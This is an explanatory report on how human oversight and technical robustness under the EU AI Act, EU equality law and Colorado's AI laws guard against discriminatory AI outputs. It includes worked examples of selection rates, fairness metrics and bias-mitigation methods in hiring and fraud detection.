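# Human oversight and technical robustness as safeguards against discriminatory AI outputs

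## What is a discriminatory AI output, and what are the two safeguards?

Employers, banks and public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to and whom to investigate for fraud. These systems take in data about a person and return a score, ranking, recommendation or sometimes a final decision. An output is discriminatory when, without lawful justification, it treats people worse because of a trait such as sex or ethnic origin, or puts people who share that trait at a disadvantage. Laws commonly require two safeguards against this. Human oversight enables people to notice a bad output and overrule it. Technical robustness means building and testing the system so that it does not produce such outputs, even when conditions change.

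In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning algorithm to find errors and fraud in applications for childcare benefits. It used nationality as a risk factor and gave applicants without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums (Deman, 2026, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*), and some parents lost custody of their children.

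### What the law forbids

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) sets out the main treaty list in the European Union (EU), which covers sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Most of the detailed rules are in four directives, which are laws that each member state must write into national law. One covers race and ethnic origin, two cover equality between men and women, and a framework directive covers the remaining grounds at work. National rules still differ because the directives only partly harmonise them.

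Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A shortlisting program does this if it subtracts points from applicants for being women. EU law does not require intent to discriminate (Meding, 2025, *It's complicated*), so the employer's good faith is not a defence. The employer also cannot defend the subtraction by showing that it improved the program's predictions. The exceptions are few and narrow. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives the example of a women's clothing brand, which may hire only women to model its clothes.

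Indirect discrimination arises from the effect of a rule that looks neutral. The idea comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. This disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company could not show that the requirements had much to do with the work. Under EU law, a neutral provision, criterion or practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which works from the European Convention on Human Rights and EU law, accidental indirect discrimination is probably more common in AI decisions than the intentional kind.

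An employer can justify indirect discrimination far more easily than direct discrimination, so it matters a great deal which of the two a court finds. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) treats this as the key reason for distinguishing them. Writers on algorithms often equate direct and indirect discrimination with the American terms disparate treatment and disparate impact. The terms correspond only loosely, because American lawyers usually tie disparate treatment to intent.

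Most AI systems never receive a person's sex or ethnicity as an input. They can still pick it up from a proxy, a permitted piece of information that reveals a protected characteristic or stands in for it. Postcodes can stand in for ethnic background, and career gaps for sex. Deman cites an algorithm of the Austrian employment service (AMS) as an example of the latter. Deleting the "sex" column from the data therefore does little if other columns together carry the same information. Proxy discrimination is usually unplanned, but a developer who wants to discriminate can also hide that intention behind a neutral-looking variable. Courts will mostly treat the use of a proxy as indirect discrimination. The exception is a trait inseparable from the protected one. Treating someone worse because of pregnancy, for example, is direct discrimination on grounds of sex.

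Systems that combine many inputs can also produce intersectional discrimination, which disadvantages people who share two or more characteristics. For example, facial recognition software has performed worse on Black women than on white women or Black men. A check that separately compares women with men and Black people with white people can understate or miss this problem.

### Statistical bias is something else

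In computer science, bias is a measurable property. The European Commission has defined algorithmic bias as systematic errors in a computer system that lead to unfair results. Discrimination is a legal conclusion that depends on questions of comparability and justification that measurement cannot settle. Bias and discrimination often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

Statistical bias does not always amount to legal discrimination. Boston used a smartphone app, Street Bump, to collect data on road conditions. Fewer people in poorer districts owned smartphones, so the data undercounted their potholes. But poverty is not on the EU treaty's list of protected characteristics, so a resident with a legal complaint would have to show that the undercount particularly affected, for example, an ethnic group.

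A system may also produce discriminatory outputs when its predictions are accurate. Suppose an employer defines a good employee as one who stays a long time, and trains a system that predicts length of stay very accurately. If women have left the company sooner in the past, the system will score women lower without making a statistical error. The employer may still be discriminating indirectly, because it needs to justify choosing length of stay as the criterion over, for instance, productivity. Deman takes this example from *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2016 article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst.

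EU legislators treat bias as a cause of discrimination without equating the two. Recital 67 in the explanatory preamble to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, refers to biases in data that are likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". It also states that such biases can grow when a system's outputs shape its later inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and an AI system shortlists 250 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome:

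- men: 250 ÷ 500 = 50%
- women: 200 ÷ 500 = 40%

The gap is 10 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio, which divides the lower rate by the higher, is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8.

Women did worse in these figures, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If someone drew 450 of the 1,000 names at random, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about twice in a thousand draws. The same ratio would be weaker evidence in a smaller sample. If 25 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women reached the shortlist, the ratio would still be 0.8, but random draws would produce a gap at least that wide about four times in ten.

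Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and one woman fewer on the shortlist would put it below that threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, listed rescission of the guidelines on its July 2026 agenda, with final action projected for November, as the National Law Review reported. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the agency's threshold, but it would not by itself repeal the ban on disparate impact in employment, which Congress wrote into statute in 1991.

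EU law has no such number. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) describes the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to an open-ended standard than to a rule. A claimant must first establish a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination, and the employer must then rebut it. Figures like those above can help with the first step. It is much less clear how large a gap suffices, and *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) notes that developers have very little consistent guidance.

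The selection rates cannot show why the gap arose or whether the employer can justify it. Answering those questions requires knowing, among other things, which applicants could do the job. Suppose a thorough assessment of all 1,000 applicants later establishes this. We can then measure the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified people the system rejects, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people it shortlists. The table gives both rates for two possible findings that fit the same shortlist.

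| Finding | Group | Qualified | Qualified and shortlisted | Unqualified and shortlisted | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers qualified | Men | 250 | 200 | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| Equal numbers qualified | Women | 250 | 150 | 50 | 40% | 20% |
| Fewer women qualified | Men | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fewer women qualified | Women | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

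If equal numbers of women and men are qualified, the whole gap arises because the system rejects qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men. If fewer women are qualified, the system makes no mistakes, but the ratio is still 0.8.

Even the second finding does not clear the employer. Someone had to decide what "qualified" means, and that decision can introduce the disadvantage, as the length-of-stay example shows. Past decisions are no safer as a standard. At St George's Hospital in London, an admissions system that learned from biased earlier choices disadvantaged women and racial minorities, but it would have looked accurate if measured against those choices. Employers also rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done.

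A fairness metric is a statistical measure of how differently a system treats groups. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, so the example fails it whichever finding is true. Equalized odds requires equal error rates, so the example fails it only if equal numbers in each group are qualified. Because metrics can conflict like this, someone has to choose between them.

### Two places to intervene

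Technical robustness acts on the system, before and during use. In the hiring example, the developer would examine the training data, compare shortlisting rates and error rates for men and women before release, change the model if the rates differ, and repeat the comparison once real applications come in. Engineers call a system robust if it keeps performing as intended despite errors, unfamiliar conditions or deliberate manipulation. A system that always marks women down by the same amount, even under those conditions, is robust in that sense. Robustness therefore protects against discrimination only if the intended behaviour includes not discriminating and somebody tests for it.

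Human oversight acts on outputs as they appear. It can take quite different forms, and using one phrase for all of them causes much confusion.

A case reviewer sees the system's output on each applicant and accepts or overrides it. In the example, a recruiter would open 1,000 files, each with a recommendation attached. Border police in the EU do similar work. Software analyses airline passenger records, and an officer decides whether to investigate a flagged traveller further.

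A monitor watches how the system runs and leaves individual cases to it. After 600 applications, the monitor might notice that the shortlist has too few women and suspend the system until someone finds out why. The monitor may never read an application, but needs running totals and the authority to stop the process.

An appeal handler looks only at decisions that somebody contests. In the example, the system rejects 550 people, and perhaps a handful complain. Appeals therefore depend on whether the rejected people know that a system assessed them and can tell what went wrong. In the Dutch benefits case, parents could not understand the decisions or exercise their rights because the algorithm was opaque.

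Corrêa and colleagues find two reasons for human oversight in the literature besides correcting bias. The first is accountability. An AI system has no legal personality, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it does. The second is empathy. A teacher who learns that a failing pupil is looking after younger siblings can make allowances that a fixed grading rule would not. Human oversight may serve both of these purposes well and still catch very little discrimination.

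### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

The EU's pairing of the two safeguards goes back to a set of advisory ethics guidelines. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes how the European Commission set up an independent expert group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for these guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019.

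The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements. The first, "Human agency and oversight", mentions a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision; a human on the loop, who monitors the system in operation; and a human in command, who decides whether and when to use it. The second, "Technical robustness and safety", covers security, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and a fallback plan. "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" is a separate requirement. Redress, including appeals, falls under accountability rather than oversight. In July 2020, after a pilot that ran from June to December 2019, the group published a self-assessment checklist based on the requirements.

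None of this was binding. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, made part of it law for the systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight and robustness each have an article, but non-discrimination appears instead in the preamble, in the rules on data, and among the fundamental rights that the other requirements are meant to protect. The act does not define discrimination and leaves existing equality law unchanged.

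Commentators disagree about how far the act addresses discrimination. Corrêa and colleagues argue that overseers are there partly to counter it, because the act requires oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. They concede that this may be "a high expectation". Deman reads the act as product-safety law, suited to reducing bias as a technical fault but not to judging discrimination, which remains a matter for the equality directives and the courts. On either reading, an employer could meet the act's requirements on oversight and robustness and still lose a discrimination case over its shortlist.

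## What does the law require of the reviewer and of the system?

The AI Act divides its duties between two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system, as an employer does when it buys software to rank applicants. The provider is responsible for nearly all the duties concerning how the system behaves, and must also design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must find suitable overseers and give them the means to do the job.

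These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in the act's Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. Most worries about discrimination concern Annex III. The European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

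### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The main reasons the legislators gave in the preamble were delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the act.

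Systems already in use get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a provider has put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. According to the preamble, this covers the whole product line, so a company that sells its first copy of a screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers in 2029 without taking on the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Equality law applies to all these systems throughout.

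The amendment also softened a duty that already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they need not guarantee any particular level.

Some critics wanted the legislators to go much further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

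### What the provider must do to the system

The act's most direct rule on discrimination concerns data. Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine the data it uses to train, validate and test the system for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it finds. If the provider of a hiring tool discovered that its examples of successful employees included few women, or that a career gap lowered a score and served as a proxy for sex, it would have to address the problem. Article 4a allows the provider to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check for bias under strict conditions.

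However, the act does not define "bias". Deman points out that psychologists and statisticians use the word for different things that need different remedies, so a provider cannot easily tell which measures the law requires. It is also unclear how probable the harm must be before a bias counts as "likely" to cause it.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Under Article 15(4), they must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance through backup or fail-safe plans. Article 15(5) also requires protection against tampering, including data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data.

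Article 15(4) also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring tool keeps learning from the employer's recent recruits. If it underrates women, the employer hires fewer of them, and the tool then has fewer examples of women who did well. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. This duty covers only systems that continue to learn after release, but Article 10(2)(f) would apply if the provider of a fixed model later used the same hiring records to train a new version.

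Most of Article 15 reads like a rule about reliability, and its text does not mention discrimination. The connection appears in the preamble, where Recital 75 lists "wrong or biased outputs" among the ways a lack of robustness can damage fundamental rights. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties of their own. Even so, this one makes it hard for a provider to argue that group differences have nothing to do with robustness. If a tool misreads foreign diplomas and so rejects qualified immigrants, the fault is both a robustness problem and a possible case of indirect discrimination.

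Article 15 is less useful against a tool that disadvantages the same group consistently and predictably, because its text does not require equal performance across groups. The provider must record in its technical documentation how accurate the system is for specific groups, but the act sets no minimum accuracy for them.

### What the overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table gives examples of what each could mean for a recruiter.

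| The overseer must be able to | Example in hiring |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the tool learned from few applicants over 60, and notice if it rejects nearly all of them |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Read the file before accepting a low ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a probability or a position among the applicants |
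| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Shortlist someone the tool rejected |
| Intervene in the system or bring it to a safe stop | Suspend the ranking halfway through a recruitment round |

The five abilities listed in Article 14 cover two jobs. A case reviewer can override individual outputs, while a monitor can watch for anomalies and stop the system. Article 14 does not require a person to check every output, and a provider could design for either job or both. None of the five abilities explicitly includes comparing groups, so a recruiter could formally have all five and still lack the selection rates for men and women.

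Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14, which names automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The act names no other cognitive bias, although overseers bring others to the work, including their own prejudices. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the provider's manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a warning alone may not achieve that.

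They also see a mismatch in who is responsible. Article 14 addresses only the provider, who controls the reviewer's screen and the instructions that come with it. But workload, time pressure, training and accountability also affect how far people defer to a machine, and the employer controls those.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority" and to give them the support they need. It does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with Article 14, so that an employer would also have to deal with the causes of that bias that it controls. Authority matters as much as knowledge. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's signature for every override, but not for acceptances, arguably lacks that authority.

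Article 14(5) sets a stricter check for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a public place. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This extra care is sensible because facial recognition has performed worse on Black women than on other groups. But there is a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can do great harm. The rule also does not cover hiring or lending.

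### How the two safeguards fit together

Deman explains that Article 9(5) of the act, part of the rules on risk management, requires providers to address risks in a set order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

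Human oversight applies mainly after the design work. Under Article 14(2), it should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the other requirements. The words "in particular" make these remaining risks the main focus of oversight without limiting it to them.

Suppose testing shows that a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, mostly because of career gaps. The provider changes how the tool treats gaps, and this reduces the difference but does not remove it. The provider could then flag applications with a gap for closer reading and explain the remaining problem in the instructions. The employer would have to give the recruiter enough time and authority to act on the flag. The provider should also learn of problems that appear in use, because the act requires it to collect and analyse data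 after release and use them in its risk management.

This order makes sense, since a single design change can correct thousands of outputs while a reviewer corrects one at a time. It also leaves the reviewer with a hard task, because the biases that persist are often those that specialists with access to the data could not remove or did not find. A recruiter can watch for a problem that the provider has described, but has little more than the files to go on when a problem is undiscovered.

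The act's wording may widen that gap. Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. Deman notes that a provider need not identify other risks. This should exclude few biases, because a provider can nearly always supply technical information, but a provider could still cite the provision to justify not looking for bias.

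### How much bias is too much?

Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. Providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but they choose both. A tool may therefore pass only because of the metric its provider picked.

It is also doubtful whether the provider's choice binds the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from work by Markus Langer and colleagues. A provider states that its hiring tool keeps every group's selection rate at 80% or more of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, a ratio of 0.75, so the output fails the provider's own test. The reviewer may still judge it fair.

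The arithmetic supports the overseer in this case. Seven interview places cannot be split equally between two groups of ten. The closest split is four to three, so the provider's rule would reject every possible shortlist of seven. The same ratio among thousands of applicants would be much stronger evidence.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the overseer need not follow the provider's metric. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, so the overseer should consider EU non-discrimination law instead. A reviewer might then accept an output that fails the metric, or object to one that passes it, for example if the tool penalises pregnancy. But non-discrimination law has no fixed threshold, so applying it is a lot to ask of a recruiter with many applications to review.

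The same uncertainty makes the oversight rules hard to enforce. To show that a reviewer deferred too much to the machine, an authority would need some idea of the right decision, and the provider, the employer and a court may each have a different one. Even then, a single case will rarely prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers knew about automation bias or use time stamps to see how long they spent on each decision.

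### The missing standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of this detail. A harmonised standard translates legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers can choose whether to use one, but if a system conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it complies with the corresponding requirement.

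In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, which concerns how a provider runs its organisation. The others were still in development.

The July 2026 data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization*, from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists the main European drafts. The label "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

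| Subject | Draft in the July 2026 list |
|---|---|
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Robustness | None listed |

An older Portail Qualité sheet gave the number prEN 18229-2 to a draft on accuracy and robustness, but the July list gives that number to transparency. The list names only 17 of the 35 European documents in development, so work on robustness may be continuing under another number. Providers can use methods from existing international standards for assessing the robustness of neural networks and treating unwanted bias, but following those standards does not give them the presumption of compliance.

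The drafts may not settle the hardest question even when they are finished. The risk management draft directs providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the summary in *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the Greek standards body ELOT. The bias draft covers, among other things, bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", according to StandICT.eu's page on prEN 18283. That is an odd test for discrimination, because an employer can be liable for a disadvantage that it never noticed or was content to accept.

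Some of these omissions may be wise. Standards committees consist largely of technical experts, and a committee that fixed a lawful level of disadvantage would be making a decision that belongs to legislators and courts. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the Commission had not done enough to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable. In October 2025 the standards bodies, which are private institutions, decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a successful consultation, with comments held over for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration,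 but two days later she asked the Commission for more openness, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### A product-safety law for a problem of rights

The technical files, the harmonised standards and the focus on providers all come from EU product-safety law, which sets similar rules for manufacturers of lifts and toys. Critics doubt that such rules are suited to addressing discrimination.

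One objection to Article 9 is that it has providers reduce risks to fundamental rights until the remaining risk is acceptable, as a manufacturer does with the risk of electric shock. Equality law, however, gives a claim to a woman whom an employer rejects because of her sex, even if the tool treated the other 999 applicants properly.

The model also relies on the manufacturer being able to find most of the danger before the sale. But bias depends heavily on who applies, what the job is and how the employer uses the scores. The legislators acknowledged in the 2026 amendment that harmful biases "could also result from the actions of the deployers". They allowed deployers to process sensitive data to look for such biases, but stated explicitly that this does not oblige them to look.

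There is still a good case for this approach. Equality law mostly applies after the harm and usually depends on someone complaining, but rejected applicants don't see the training data or other applicants' scores. The AI Act requires the provider to look for bias before the tool is used, and correcting a fault then corrects it for every employer that buys the tool. The Act can also help with later claims, because the amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

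Because the equality directives still define discrimination, the act's main weakness is practical. It requires companies to look for bias and record what they find, but provides very little guidance on whether the result is good enough.

### Colorado's different route

Colorado began by targeting discrimination directly. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which covered both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact. Companies that took certain steps, such as running a risk-management programme and assessing their systems' impact, were presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could rebut this. People could appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Only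 the state attorney general could enforce the act.

The duty of care was controversial from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but objected in his signing statement that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. That description of American law is questionable, because employers have faced liability for unintended disparate impact since *Griggs* in 1971. Business groups complained that a small company that buys a hiring tool cannot inspect the model and may not know what reasonable care requires of it. They also feared that compliance costs would drive developers out of the state.

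Consumer and civil-rights advocates defended the duty because it made companies search for discrimination that individuals could not see. Existing law already forbade much of this discrimination, but someone had to discover and prove it.

The legislature first delayed the act from February to 30 June 2026. SB 26-189 then replaced it in May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect. The new law drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination but keeps a qualified right to human review. Supporters say it removes an uncertain liability and still lets people challenge a bad decision, while ordinary discrimination law continues to apply. Critics object that it moves the burden back to the individual.

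The two jurisdictions now rely on people in different ways. The AI Act requires human oversight while a system is in use, whether or not anybody complains. It gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role, but no general right to human review. EU data protection law provides for human intervention, but only for certain decisions made without human involvement. Colorado gives the affected person a right to review, which helps only those who use it. A reviewer who sees only a few contested rejections may correct them all without learning that the tool treated women worse than men.

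## How is a system built to avoid discriminatory outputs?

The AI Act requires providers to look for bias in their data and to take appropriate measures against it, but lets them choose the measures. Which measure suits a system depends largely on how the bias got in.

### Where bias enters

Suppose a software company builds a tool to rank job applicants, using its customers' past hiring records. Four of the company's decisions can introduce bias.

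The company first chooses a target, which is what the system predicts. Nobody records who is a "good employee", so the company picks something it can measure, such as sales, a manager's rating or length of stay. As the length-of-stay example showed, the wrong target can disadvantage women even if every prediction is correct.

Training then requires labels, the recorded values of the target for people in the training data. If managers gave women lower ratings than men for the same work, the system will learn to rate women lower too, as the St George's admissions system did.

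Sampling determines whose records the system learns from. Amazon trained a hiring tool on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The tool learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women", as *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) recounts, and Amazon scrapped it.

Finally, the company selects features, the pieces of information that the system receives about each applicant. A feature can act as a proxy, and it can also be a worse guide to ability for some people than for others. For example, years of continuous employment are a poor measure of the ability of someone who took time out to raise children.

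Article 10(2) of the AI Act similarly requires providers to attend to their design choices, their labelling and their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Article 10(3) adds that the data must be sufficiently representative. Unrepresentative data and a bad target need different remedies. A larger and better balanced sample does not fix a bad target, because it only helps the tool predict the wrong thing more accurately.

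### Why deleting the sex column is not enough

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the tool has no data on their sex. It shortlists 60% of applicants without a career gap and 20% of those with one, and more women than men have a gap.

| | Men | Men shortlisted | Women | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 450 | 270 | 300 | 180 |
| Career gap | 50 | 10 | 200 | 40 |
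| Total | 500 | 280 (56%) | 500 | 220 (44%) |

The tool treats a man and a woman with the same career history identically, yet the selection-rate ratio is 0.79. Deleting the career-gap column as well might help, but part-time work, degree subject and hobbies may together carry much of the same information. Each deletion may also remove something the employer has a good reason to consider. And if the company has no record of anyone's sex, it cannot fill in this table.

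### Three places to act

Developers can change the data before training, the training itself, or the scores that come out.

Developers often reweight the data so that some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the records cover 600 men, of whom the employer hired 300, and 400 women, of whom it hired 100. The overall hiring rate is 40%. If sex and hiring were unrelated, the records would contain 160 hired women, so the developer gives each of the 100 women actually hired a weight of 1.6. Hired men get a weight of 0.8, rejected men 1.2 and rejected women 0.8. Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 40%, which makes the system less likely to associate success with being a man. However, reweighting cannot correct an individual label. If the employer rejected a strong candidate because she was a woman, the record still shows a rejection. Correcting the label would take new evidence,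 such as a fresh assessment of her work by people who do not know her sex.

A fairness constraint changes what the system learns to do. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. The developer can instead have it minimise

prediction error + λ × gap in selection rates

where λ (lambda) is a number that the developer sets. At zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the gap shrinks and the measured error usually grows. The developer can use a different metric in place of selection rates. Training requires data on sex, but the finished model does not need to know the sex of the people it scores.

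The third option is to adjust the model's scores or the cut-off without changing the model itself. If a cut-off of 70 admits 50% of men and 40% of women, lowering it to 66 for women might admit 50% of them too. This takes little work, and an employer can do it with a tool that it bought and cannot retrain.

A lower cut-off for women is also the option most likely to be unlawful. A man who scores 68 would miss the shortlist, while a woman with the same score would make it. EU law would ordinarily treat this as direct sex discrimination. The Court of Justice has kept the exception for positive action narrow. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. An automatic lower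 cut-off for all women is hard to fit within those limits. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

A serious argument for separate cut-offs is that a single cut-off can treat equally able people differently. If the tool underrates women, a woman who scores 66 may be as able as a man who scores 70. But the developer can usually pursue the same aim by retraining the model so that a score means the same for both groups, which avoids a rule that depends on each applicant's sex.

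### Why the metrics conflict

All these methods need a fairness metric to aim at, and no system can satisfy every reasonable one except in special cases. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an equation that connects four quantities. Suppose an agency uses a system to flag benefit claims for fraud investigation. For any group of claimants:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group's claims that are fraudulent.
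- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of fraudulent claims that the system misses.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of honest claims that the system flags.

The equation is

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of all claims, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of all claims. Dividing that by 1 − p, the honest share of claims, gives the share of honest claims that are wrongly flagged.

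Two hypothetical groups have 1,000 claims each and differ only in their base rates of fraud. The system has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, so in each group 80% of flagged claims are fraudulent and the system misses 20% of the fraud.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims | 500 | 800 |
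| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An honest person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. The agency could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 0.8, but by the equation the FNR would then have to be 80%, so the system would miss 400 of group A's 500 fraudulent claims. The system also doesn't meet a standard of equal selection rates, because it flags half of group A's claims and a fifth of group B's.

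This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were accurate. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates must have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

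The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes, but it shrinks as predictions improve. If the fraud system's PPV rose to 0.95 with the same FNR, the false positive rates would be about 4% and 1%, a gap of 3 percentage points rather than 15.

The base rates may also be inaccurate. An agency that has investigated group A more often will have found more of its fraud, so a recorded rate of 50% against 20% may partly reflect where investigators looked. The equation holds for any rates, so it cannot be used to check whether they are accurate.

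The choice of metric depends on which mistake matters more in each use. In benefit fraud detection, the obvious concern is the false positive rate, because false positives are people wrongly accused, while in hiring the concern is the rejection of qualified people.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can sometimes reduce a group difference without losing accuracy, even though metrics can conflict. They can usually build many models that predict about equally well but make mistakes on different people. Small changes in the features, the weights or even the random starting point of training can produce such models.

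A developer can use this freedom by training, for example, 200 versions of the hiring tool, setting aside those that predict too poorly, and comparing the selection-rate ratios of the rest. Suppose the most accurate version is right 81.0% of the time with a ratio of 0.72, and another is right 80.8% of the time with a ratio of 0.86. Few employers could justify choosing the first version for an extra 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

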